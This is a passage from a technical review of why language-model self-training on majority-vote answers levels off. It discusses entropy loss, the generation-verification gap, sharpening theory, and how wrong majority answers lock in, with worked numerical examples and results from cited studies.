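For example, a model might use method X 80 percent of the time and method Y 20 percent of the time. With pushes proportional to 1 − p, each sample of X pushes the model towards X with a strength of 0.2, and each sample of Y pushes it towards Y with a strength of 0.8. Ten typical samples contain eight of X and two of Y, so the total push is 1.6 in each direction and the adjustments cancel.

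The result holds only on average. Individual updates still move the model at random, so some methods disappear by chance. The result also means that unfiltered self-training has no tendency to improve a model, a point that *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes as well. Voting loops are designed to depart from exact sampling, because the improvement comes from the filter, but most also depart from it in ways unrelated to the vote.

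### Five rounds without a vote

Sumit and colleagues measured two of these departures with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round, the model wrote one short answer to each of 3,000 factual questions and then trained on all of its answers, right or wrong. Over four rounds of training, the average entropy per token of those answers fell 60 percent, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3 percent at the start to 56.7 percent after the fifth round.

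One departure was truncated sampling. The program used a top-p setting of 0.95, so it drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the program always picks it, and the alternatives never reach the training data. The program had only one option for 73 percent of tokens at the start and 90 percent after five rounds. Truncation therefore reinforces itself, because the program has only one option more often when the model's entropy is lower.

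The other difference was that training used each answer twice. If a model is evenly split between two answers, two fresh samples differ half the time, and their effects on the model then roughly cancel. But two passes over the same sample always push the model in the same direction.

To separate the effects, Sumit and colleagues changed the loop in several ways and calculated how much entropy the model kept in an average round:

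| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

Repeated fitting caused most of the fall in entropy, and truncation caused the rest. The version with half of the answers has as many training steps as the single-pass version but loses twice as much entropy per round, so a single pass helps partly because it involves less training and partly because it avoids repetition. Without repeated fitting or truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last. The zero-gradient argument predicts this result, but it comes from only one run.

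This loop differs greatly from self-training on majority answers. It had no vote or other signal that could improve the model and no written-out reasoning, and its answers were at most 32 tokens long. Entropy per token also can't show whether a model has given up a method or just settled on fixed wording. The experiment does show that a model's output can narrow sharply over a few rounds without a filter, and with almost no effect on accuracy.

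In one variation, closer to a vote, the loop kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. It retained 83.0 percent of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1 percent when it kept a random half. A majority filter also favours outputs that the model produces readily, so it might speed up narrowing in the same way, but this was a single run with a different selection rule.

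Repetition could also have contributed to the loss of diversity in the single-model runs by Subramaniam and colleagues. Their settings include two passes over the data per round for Phi-3's generators but only one for Mistral's, and the single Mistral model also became less diverse. If that model used the same settings as Mistral's generators, repetition within a round can't be the whole explanation, but every round reused the same 500 questions, so repetition across rounds could still have contributed.

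### Low temperatures and reward rules

Many loops sample at a temperature below 1, which also departs from exact sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, the earlier model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 picks the first one 69 percent of the time. If training reproduces those samples exactly, that token's new probability is 0.69, and sampling at the same temperature raises it further. After four rounds it reaches 0.95, though there has been no evidence that the token is the best choice.

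This may help to explain an older sign of narrowing. Huang and colleagues sampled their training paths at a temperature of 0.7, and the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training. A model that copied its training samples perfectly would behave at a temperature of 1 as the old model did at 0.7, so the low sampling temperature alone could account for a rise to about 1.0. The remaining difference may come from filtering by vote, but the researchers compared only four temperatures (0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5), so it is too small to interpret with confidence.

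Training repeatedly on the same examples is a less likely cause in that experiment. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 320,000 examples in total. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so with up to 128 examples per question, there could be as many as 960,000 examples. The model probably didn't get through its training data even once, although each reasoning path did appear in several formats.

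In vote-rewarded reinforcement learning, the update rule matters as well. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses what happens to two correct solutions, a and b, when both earn the same reward. Under GRPO, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same on average. Nothing pulls the ratio back, however, if a small batch happens to contain more of one than the other, so chance losses can accumulate. Under another rule in the same analysis, the logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate

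(p_a − p_b) / ρ,

where ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. Two equally likely solutions stay equal only if their probabilities match exactly. Any small lead makes itself larger, until one solution has nearly all the probability. The analysis assumes rewards for correct solutions, but the same equations would apply to solutions that match a majority answer, as long as the majority answer stays the same.

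### What happened to solutions over several rounds

The most detailed measurements come from *Progress or Regress?* (2025), in which Wu, Li and Liu followed Mistral-7B through five iterations of training. The first iteration used the solutions supplied with each dataset, and the later ones used the model's own. After each iteration, they sampled 50 solutions per problem and measured variety separately among the correct and incorrect ones. They counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings with embeddings and, for GSM8K, calculated the fraction of equations that were distinct. The two correct restaurant solutions would score 83 percent on this last measure, because they contain six equations, five of them distinct.

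All the measures of variety fell over the iterations, among both correct and incorrect solutions. Greater accuracy can't be the whole reason, because it wouldn't explain the fall among correct solutions. Variety fell both when the model trained on correct solutions and when it trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning.

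Diversity was already falling while accuracy was still rising. With finetuning on correct solutions, Mistral's score on GSM8K rose from 61.8 percent after the first iteration to 68.9 percent at its best. Across the study, gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five iterations. This timing fits the idea that narrowing eventually stops the gains. It fits the example of methods X and Y equally well, where the model improves by narrowing to the better method and stops improving when it has no worse method left to drop.

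Wu and colleagues call the combination of higher accuracy and lost abilities *self-improvement reversal*. They trained the models on GSM8K, then tested them on harder algebra problems. Repeated finetuning on correct solutions lowered accuracy on these problems. DPO raised it but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems. They suggest that falling diversity may be responsible, but they did not test this separately.

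Given up to 64 attempts, the model from the first iteration found the correct answer to nearly all the problems that it had originally missed and later models solved. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for the common-sense questions, which have five options each, because random guessing would almost always hit the right one within 64 attempts.

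Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, found a more mixed pattern. Their system, SOAR, writes Python programs to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the program must apply it to a new grid. SOAR samples and revises thousands of programs per puzzle, then finetunes the model on a selection of them.

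SOAR also trains on failed programs, using a method called hindsight relabelling. A program that turns every grid upside down may be wrong for the puzzle it was written for, but it correctly solves a different puzzle, whose answer is the upside-down grid. SOAR creates that puzzle and trains on it together with the program.

Pourcel and colleagues measured solution diversity by converting programs to embeddings and taking the average distance between them. On puzzles that SOAR had solved, diversity fell steadily over the iterations. Part of that fall could reflect more programs being correct, since correct programs for the same puzzle have to do the same thing. On unsolved puzzles, diversity dropped after the first iteration and then levelled off, which the researchers think may be due to the relabelled failures. They name low diversity as a likely bottleneck, because the gains shrank over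 time even though some variety remained on unsolved puzzles.

Neither study relied on a vote to choose its training data. Wu and colleagues compared answers with an answer key, and in its main training phase SOAR ran its programs and checked their output against known grids. Solutions can therefore grow alike without any wrong majorities, but these results can't show whether voting speeds up or slows the narrowing.

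*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compares training with and without majority voting, using Self-BLEU, which measures how much of the wording in one output also appears in others. A higher score means less variety. Without a filter, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. With a majority vote, it rose only to about 0.40, and the result was about the same when answers were checked for correctness. Voting thus slowed the convergence in wording, perhaps because it removed many repetitive, low-quality outputs. A filter also leaves fewer examples to train on, which could have a similar effect.

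Filtering can make a loop less repetitive and still leave too much repetition for a later vote. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), which applies self-training to questions about images, describes majority voting as compressing a model's output. It also reports that coverage over ten attempts drops, partly because of lower sampling diversity.

Some loss of answer diversity is unavoidable as accuracy rises. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separates this loss from the avoidable part by finetuning models to play games and comparing the spread of their moves with the widest spread possible at the same accuracy. Most models fell well below that limit within the first few passes over the data, so they lost more variety than their accuracy required. Because this happened in ordinary finetuning, a single round of a self-training loop could already cause much of the loss.

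### Narrowing and declining accuracy

People often connect narrowing with *model collapse*, in which models that train repeatedly on generated text first lose rare content from their output and eventually perform worse. Model collapse is broader than the collapse that can follow vote-rewarded training.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens of general text and trained on them, with no vote or check for correctness. The smaller model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text it was given to start each passage. The larger model's score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

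Nakamura and colleagues then compared the diversity of the generated texts with the test scores and found no consistent relationship. They conclude that a lack of diversity was probably not the main cause of the decline. They point instead to quality, because another language model, GPT-4o, usually chose the original training text over the generated text, and did so more often in later rounds. However, their diversity score compares texts across a whole collection, so it would detect a narrower range of subjects more easily than a model solving one kind of problem in only one way.

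## The case that the vote runs out of information

Self-training on majority answers would plateau even if the model's solutions stayed as varied as they were at the start. Each round makes individual solutions more likely to end in the majority answer. Once nearly all of them do, a vote gives the same answer as a single sample, so another round adds nothing.

On this view, training can raise a model's single-sample accuracy only to the accuracy of its majority vote, and improvement stops when the two meet. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, describe this as the standard account of training on votes, although they dispute it. Training on a question's majority answer makes that answer more frequent but adds no information about whether it is correct. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, make the same point about a model that adapts to one question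 at a time. If the majority answer is wrong, agreement among the model's own answers provides no independent evidence of the error.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that makes this argument precise. They divide self-improvement into three steps: a model generates outputs, a verifier scores them, and training moves the model towards the outputs with better scores. The *generation-verification gap* between a generator f and a verifier g is

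gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is average accuracy, û_g is the verifier's score for an output, and w turns the score into a weight. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for the generator's outputs after this reweighting. With a simple filter, the weight is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, so the gap is the accuracy of the passing outputs minus the accuracy of all outputs.

Song and colleagues did not study voting, but it fits the definition. A path has a weight of 1 if it reaches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. All the surviving paths for a question then end in the same answer, so their accuracy is simply the majority accuracy:

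gap = majority accuracy − single-sample accuracy.

In the example of four questions with five sampled answers each, the gap is 50 − 35 = 15 points. The surviving paths were 55 percent correct, rather than 50, because the training set contains more paths from questions with a larger vote share, whereas the definition weights every question equally. In the 2022 experiment with PaLM, one round closed only about half of the gap, so the vote had clearly not run out of information by then.

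If a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p, the filter raises accuracy on that question by 1 − p when the majority is right and lowers it by p when the majority is wrong. These gains and losses can cancel across questions. Suppose 60 percent of the paths reach the right answer on half the questions, and 40 percent do on the other half, where a single wrong answer is more common. Majority accuracy and single-sample accuracy are then both 50 percent, so training would make the model's answers more uniform without changing its average accuracy.

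The gap also limits how much one round can achieve. Song and colleagues write the improvement from round t to round t + 1 as

J(f_{t+1}) − J(f_t) ≥ gap − ε,

where ε is the largest difference between the trained model's accuracy and that of the filtered outputs. Because this difference can go in either direction, the improvement is also at most gap + ε. When the gap closes, any further change in accuracy has to come from imperfect imitation of the filtered outputs.

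With voting, the gap depends only on final answers. Variety in the solutions could still affect ε, for instance if training on several methods helped a model handle new questions better.

### A plateau with no change in solution style

Suppose a model trains on 100 questions and samples enough paths to find its most common answer to each. On 70 of them, the right answer starts with 50 percent of the paths and leads. On the other 30, a wrong answer has 50 percent and the right one has 30 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, while the other answers keep their proportions to one another. (The odds of an answer with probability p are p divided by 1 − p.)

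The majority answer starts with odds of 1, so after one round its odds are 2.72 and its probability is 73.1 percent. This is also the model's accuracy on the 70 questions where the majority answer is right. On the other 30, the right answer gets three fifths of the remaining 26.9 percent, or 16.1 percent. Average accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 73.1 + 0.3 × 16.1 = 56.0 percent.

| | Accuracy where the right answer leads | Accuracy where a wrong answer leads | Average accuracy | Gap |
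|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 26.0 points |
| After round 1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 14.0 points |
| After round 2 | 88.1% | 7.2% | 63.8% | 6.2 points |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 2.8% | 67.5% | 2.5 points |
| After round 4 | 98.2% | 1.1% | 69.1% | 0.9 points |

The gains shrink from 12.0 points to 7.8, 3.7 and 1.5, and accuracy approaches 70 percent, the accuracy of the majority vote before any training. A model that fitted the filtered data perfectly would reach 70 percent in one round, because it would always give the majority answer. So the number of rounds before the plateau depends on how far each round moves the model.

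Solution style plays no part in this explanation. The table would be the same whether the paths to a majority answer used one method or 50. In the example of methods X and Y, a model gradually drops its less reliable method, which produces a similar curve for a different reason. The shape of a learning curve therefore can't show which explanation is right. Comparing majority accuracy with single-sample accuracy when the gains stop is more useful. If majority accuracy is still much higher, the vote has not run out of information.

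In the example, coverage with ten attempts per question falls even though no method disappears. With two attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 67.8 percent before training to 70.6 percent after round 4. With ten, it drops from 99.1 to 73.1 percent, because the model now almost never gives the right answer to the 30 questions where that answer started in second place. A drop in coverage may therefore mean only that the model has stopped giving its less common answers.

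Taking more samples per vote doesn't raise the 70 percent limit. Wang and colleagues showed in their 2026 analysis of majority-vote labels that extra samples can't correct the vote when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong.

The example's main simplification is treating every question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can change its answer to another, and some models end up more accurate than their first majority vote. Wilson and colleagues dispute the standard account for this reason. Even so, they found that training on votes mainly makes single-sample answers more consistent.

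### Sharpening towards a fixed target

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general theory of why a model can improve without outside information. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that processing data can't add information about its original source. Training a model on its own outputs therefore can't give it knowledge it didn't already contain.

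Their explanation is that some of a model's knowledge is hard to reach by sampling. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. A program can sample many responses, score them and keep the best, and training then makes the model likely to write such responses on the first try. The model can then use its knowledge with less computation. This fits the 2022 experiment, in which one path after training was almost as accurate as a vote over 40 paths before it.

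The theory calls this process *sharpening*. It starts with a self-reward r, a score calculated from the original model alone. For a question x, a fully sharpened model gives the response

argmax_y r(y | x; π_base),

meaning the response y with the highest score according to the original model, π_base. Huang, Block and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the best response with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. The original model fixes this target, so a model that has reached it can't improve further by pursuing the same reward.

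Their proofs mostly use the log-probability of the whole response as the reward, which can favour a different answer from a majority vote. In the earlier example of the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108, suppose a model uses Euclid's algorithm in 35 percent of its paths, prime factors in 25 percent and the faulty shortcut in 40 percent, and always words each method the same way. The reward favours the shortcut, which gives 3, because it is the most probable response. A vote picks 9 because the two correct methods together make up 60 percent of the paths.

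If the model lost one of the correct methods, the shortcut could also win the vote. So varied solutions can raise the limit that voting sets, although they don't affect how training then moves the model toward that limit.

The theory also agrees that a plateau can come after one round. The main theorem on finetuning considers a model that samples N responses per question and trains on the most probable one. A single round is enough to sharpen the model if three conditions hold:

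- the model is flexible enough to reproduce the selected responses
- it trains on enough questions
- N is large enough for the best response to appear among the samples.

The required N is proportional to the average of 1/π_base(y* | x) divided by ε, where y* is the best response and ε is the tolerated fraction. If the best response always has a probability of 1 percent and the tolerated fraction is 10 percent, this ratio is 100 / 0.1, or 1,000. A model that samples only 32 responses could need several rounds or miss the best response altogether.

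Experiments gave the theory some support. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding. For some of these models and tasks, the researchers also trained the model on responses chosen this way, and accuracy improved.

When a plateau appears can depend on how accuracy is measured. The same paper proves that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if its probability is above one half. Suppose each answer in the 100-question example had only one written solution. After the first round, the majority answer would then have a probability of 73.1 percent, so greedy accuracy would already be 70 percent, while the average accuracy of random samples would be only 56.0 percent. A researcher who measured only greedy accuracy would see no improvement in rounds 2 to 4.

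### Two proofs that the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), proved that vote-rewarded reinforcement learning follows much the same course as the 100-question example. In their analysis, each update maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous model. This penalty limits how much an update changes the model, and a larger β allows less change.

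The exact solution multiplies the probability of every path that reaches the majority answer by e^{1/β}, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

p × e^{1/β} / (p × e^{1/β} + 1 − p).

Its odds are therefore e^{1/β} times as large as before. The 100-question example is the case of β = 1.

Real updates go only part of the way to this solution, and the theorem allows for that. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes that answer more probable. The second condition is too weak as stated, because a probability could rise forever and still level off at, say, 70 percent. The proof makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution.

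Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer tends to 1. If every update reaches the exact solution, each update eventually multiplies the total probability of the other answers by about e^{−1/β}. With β = 1, about 37 percent of that probability then remains after each update.

The theorem also implies that solution paths reaching the majority answer keep their original relative proportions to the end. In this idealised process, which has no chance losses or repeated fitting, accuracy therefore plateaus without any loss of diversity among those solutions.

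He and colleagues checked the result by training a model on one mathematics problem at a time, with 1,024 sampled paths per update. On four problems, the majority answer's share of the paths rose from between 6.6 and 15.1 percent to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 updates, and the majority answer never changed. These conditions favour the theorem, because a vote among 1,024 paths is very stable and no other questions affect the model. Still, the results show that an answer that starts with under 7 percent of the paths can end up with almost all of them.

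A second test raises doubts about fitting the votes perfectly. The researchers sampled eight paths for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards from those votes, and updated the model 1,024 times without voting again. The model came to match every one of the fixed majority answers, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The 100-question example suggests that a perfect fit would reach the limit in one round, but it does not show how that fit would affect other questions.

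*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem without assuming that the majority stays the same. It assumes instead that there are finitely many possible outputs, each with a nonzero probability at the start, and that one is strictly more probable than the rest. Each vote uses at least two samples, and the penalty again applies to the distance from the previous model. Under these conditions, the probability of the output that was most probable at the start tends to 1.

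The proof relies on the fact that a more probable output wins more votes on average, so each update increases its lead. Suppose answer A has a probability of 60 percent, answer B has 40 percent, and the vote uses two samples. If A and B split the reward when they tie, A's average reward is 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4. With β = 1, the update multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^{0.6 − 0.4}, or about 1.22, which raises A's probability to about 65 percent.

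The theorem uses this average reward, but a real program has only the result of its latest vote. If it breaks ties at random, B has a 40 percent chance of winning the first vote. If B wins, a full update would raise it to about 64 percent and make it the new leader. Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover such random votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also notes that with sampled votes the outcome remains random even if each step is small. Larger votes reduce the risk, but when two answers are close, either can still win.

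### What changes when the original model stays the reference

Both theorems depend on penalising distance from the *previous* model, so that the effects of successive updates build up. Many training methods penalise distance from the original model instead. The best distribution is then

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^{r(y)/β},

where r(y) is 1 for paths that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The factor always applies to the original probabilities, so it works only once. As long as the majority answers stay the same, every round aims at the same distribution. He and colleagues begin with this version and replace the original model with the latest one before proving their theorem.

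In the 100-question example, a penalty of this kind with β = 1 would hold average accuracy at 56.0 percent, no matter how many rounds followed. Majority accuracy would still be 70 percent, leaving a gap of 14 points. Average accuracy could reach 63.8 percent with β = 1/2 and 69.1 percent with β = 1/4. The penalty can therefore cause a plateau even if the model's solutions are still varied and its majority answers are still more accurate than its average answer.

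A similar formula applies when the reward is the original model's log-probability for the whole output. The best distribution is then proportional to π_base(y)^{1 + 1/β}, which for β = 1 means squaring every probability and rescaling. For a single token, this is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. Chen and colleagues stress that the two differ for longer texts, because lowering the temperature changes each token's probabilities without fully accounting for how likely the possible continuations are.

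### How fast the gap closed when models judged themselves

Earlier experiments by Song and colleagues provide evidence that a model can use up its own feedback quickly. They trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Each model wrote solutions to the questions, then judged each solution by writing a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect, rather than by taking a vote. It then trained on the solutions it had judged correct and repeated the process.

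The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds at every size. It was fairly small to begin with. In separate measurements on GSM8K, this kind of judging gave gaps of 1.8 to 4.1 points for the four models. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the MATH competition problems, the improvement ended within four rounds.

Larger models did not keep improving for longer, even though the largest had more to gain relative to the errors it still made. Song and colleagues calculate this relative gap by dividing the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. It was 14.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 21.8 percent for the 72-billion-parameter model, but it closed at a similar rate in both.

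The gap shrank even faster when the 7-billion-parameter model scored each solution by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" and the filter kept roughly the top 30 percent. The initial gap was larger, at 7.2 points, but it was close to zero after one round. In the experiments, this method pushed accuracy on individual questions to extremes, while written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most questions. The contrast resembles the difference between fitting the majority answers perfectly in one round and moving towards them gradually.

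After the first round, the two smaller models were more accurate than the filtered solutions they had trained on. Song and colleagues attribute this extra gain to answer format rather than to judging. At first, the models sometimes gave correct answers in a form that the strict scoring program didn't accept, and training fixed this. A model needs to learn a format only once, so such gains can make the first round look unusually successful and later rounds worse by comparison.

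These results support the argument about voting only indirectly. A model that judges solutions can, in principle, reject a popular wrong answer, which a vote never does. The gap could also close either because the model's solutions improved or because training made it a worse judge. Song and colleagues compared different models and found that, with the same judge, the gap was smaller when a stronger model wrote the solutions, probably because its errors were harder to detect. This favours the first explanation, but they didn't separate the two effects across the rounds of training.

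The gap also varies greatly with the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, so there was almost nothing to learn from judging even before the first round. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right only 8.8 percent of the time, but its gap was 17.0 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on the same puzzles.

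### Where the two explanations overlap

Song and colleagues suggest that a loss of diversity may have stopped the gains. They measured diversity in the 7-billion-parameter model by its coverage, or pass@k, which rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. They think the model probably failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

This kind of diversity concerns answers more than methods. The 100-question example shows the same pattern, in which coverage at two attempts rises while coverage at ten falls, even though its solutions never become more alike in style. The measurements therefore fit a vote that has run out of information as well as they fit a narrowing of methods, and both could happen in the same run.

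A further experiment suggests that wrong answers caused coverage to fall. When the researchers replaced the model's own judgements with true answers, coverage no longer fell over the rounds. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, coverage still fell, because that judge also accepted some wrong answers. By contrast, Wu, Li and Liu found that Mistral's correct solutions became less varied even with an answer key. Together, the results suggest that solutions can become more alike without reducing coverage, although the two studies used different models and training settings.

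### Why further rounds may do harm

A vote that has run out of information explains why accuracy would level off, but in some training runs accuracy rises and then falls. Song and colleagues' inequality allows for this, because when the gap is close to zero, even a small copying error can make a round's overall effect negative, and such errors can add up.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proved that this happens in linear regression, a much simpler setting where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from examples with noisy labels. Each later model learns from new examples labelled by the previous model, with no further noise added. There are more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the procedure chooses the set whose weights are smallest overall.

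A new model can recover only the part of its predecessor's weights that the new examples reveal, and the rest is lost. This loss improves the predictions where it removes noise that came from the original labels, but worsens them where it removes signal. If the data vary most in the direction that carries the signal, the noise disappears faster than the signal does.

Wu, Yang and Sun give exact formulas for a case with one such direction. The error from lost signal after t rounds of self-training is

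r²s × (1 − (s / (s + τ))^{t+1})²,

where r² is the strength of the signal and s is the variance of the data in its direction, compared with 1 in every other direction. The last quantity, τ, is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus one. A second formula gives the remaining error, which comes from the original noise and from the random choice of examples. With r² = 1, s = 25, twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 4, the formulas give these errors:

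| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 4.037 | 4.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 2.053 | 2.195 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 1.058 | 1.366 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.558 | 1.085 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.306 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 1.099 | 0.178 | 1.277 |

The total error follows a U shape and is lowest after three rounds. If training continued forever, the error would approach 25, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The U shape occurs only if the data vary more in some directions than in others.

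This setting is only an analogy for what may happen in a language model, because it has no vote, filter or written reasoning, and it uses new examples in every round, whereas many language-model experiments reuse the same questions. It still shows that a loop without new information can help at first and then do harm, even if no wrong answer ever wins a vote. The harm comes from incomplete copying. When there are at least as many examples as features, each new model reproduces its predecessor exactly, and the error stays the same in every round.

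## The case that wrong majorities and easy questions set the limit

Two further explanations for the plateau start from the fact that the majority answer to a hard question is often wrong. If training rewards a wrong majority answer, that answer gains votes and becomes harder to overturn. If a filter with access to the true answers removes the wrong answer instead, the question adds little or nothing to the training data, and the model trains mostly on questions it can already answer.

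### How a wrong majority grows

Take the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108 once more. The right answer is 9, but suppose the model gives 3 in 55 percent of its paths and 9 in the other 45 percent. Each update takes a vote among nine paths and multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.65, which is the formula from He and colleagues with β = 2. This is what happens if 3 wins every vote:

| Updates | Paths that answer 3 (wrong) | Paths that answer 9 (right) | Chance that 9 wins the next vote |
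|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The right answer starts with better than a one-in-three chance of winning the majority vote. After it loses two votes, its chance is about one in 28, and after four, about one in 1,100. The average reward rises throughout because more paths match the majority, so the model would appear to improve steadily to a researcher without an answer key.

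The wrong answer has only about a 51 percent chance of winning the first four votes in a row. If 9 wins the first vote instead, its share rises to 57 percent and it becomes the most likely winner of the next vote.

Under GRPO, the remaining correct paths also get a larger penalty as they become rarer. If five of nine paths agree, each path outside the majority scores −1.12. If eight agree, the remaining path scores −2.83, even if it is the only correct one in the group. Once all nine agree, every score is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

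In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 30 passes of vote-rewarded training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Average single-sample accuracy barely changed, from 6.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model solved fewer problems. Before training, it solved seven of the 30 at least once in 16 attempts. After training, it was right every time on two problems and never on the other 28, so it no longer solved at least five problems that it had sometimes solved before.

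He and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded confident outputs instead of agreement with the majority vote. Training didn't change whether the model's greedy answer was correct on 22 of the problems. The answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

### How early luck picks the winner

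When two answers start close together, a few lucky votes can decide which one takes over. *The Race Is Decided Early!* gives a formula for the chance that the answer in second place wins:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ((g + B) / (σ√η)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The leader's starting advantage, g, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The effective size of an update is η, and σ measures how much randomness the votes add over the whole race. B corrects for any side effects that training on one answer has on the others, and is zero if there are none.

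When B is zero, the runner-up wins 31 percent of the time if the leader's advantage is half of σ√η, 16 percent if it equals σ√η, and 2 percent if it is twice σ√η. Cutting the update size η to a quarter halves √η, so an advantage that gave the runner-up a 31 percent chance now gives it 16 percent. Smaller updates therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

Luck matters mostly at the beginning, because once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most votes and each reward widens the lead. In a simulation with eight paths per vote, the lead changed for the last time in 90 percent of runs long before the typical run settled on an answer.

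The researchers tested the theory on three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by giving a single letter without written reasoning. In most runs, a model trained on one question until one letter reached a probability of 95 percent.

The Brier score measures the forecasts' error as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Without the correction B, the formula scored 0.243 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.269 for Llama-3.2-1B, about the same as always forecasting 50 percent. With B, it scored 0.146 and 0.141.

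The correction matters because all the answers depend on the same internal numbers. When training lowers the probability of the losing answers, it also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer shares more of those numbers with them. An answer that starts ahead can therefore still be likely to lose.

Lock-in looked permanent. The researchers kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the majority answer didn't change on any of the 1,792 questions where it had locked in. On 113 of the 500 questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's most common answer was wrong and its second most common was right, so chance could sometimes put the right answer first.

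It is hard to tell how much of this carries over to written-out mathematics, because a single letter from a list of ten is a much simpler output than a long solution with a free-form answer. The training also left out the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier model, and the formula does not cover cases where a third answer catches up with the two most common ones. The forecasts ranked the outcomes well, but their probabilities were overconfident for some models and underconfident for another.

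When 64 questions shared one model, the answer that led at the start won on 68 percent of them, compared with 83 percent when each question had its own run. This result bears directly on larger training runs, because what happens to one question depends partly on the others in the set.

### From one wrong answer to the same answer everywhere

Wrong majorities that grow separately on each question can't make accuracy collapse to near zero. In the 100-question example, the model settled on a wrong answer for 30 questions, and average accuracy still rose to 70 percent. For accuracy to collapse, the model must also stop answering correctly on questions where its majority answer was once right.

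Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how the final answer arises. The model gives each possible answer k a score for question x,

score = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

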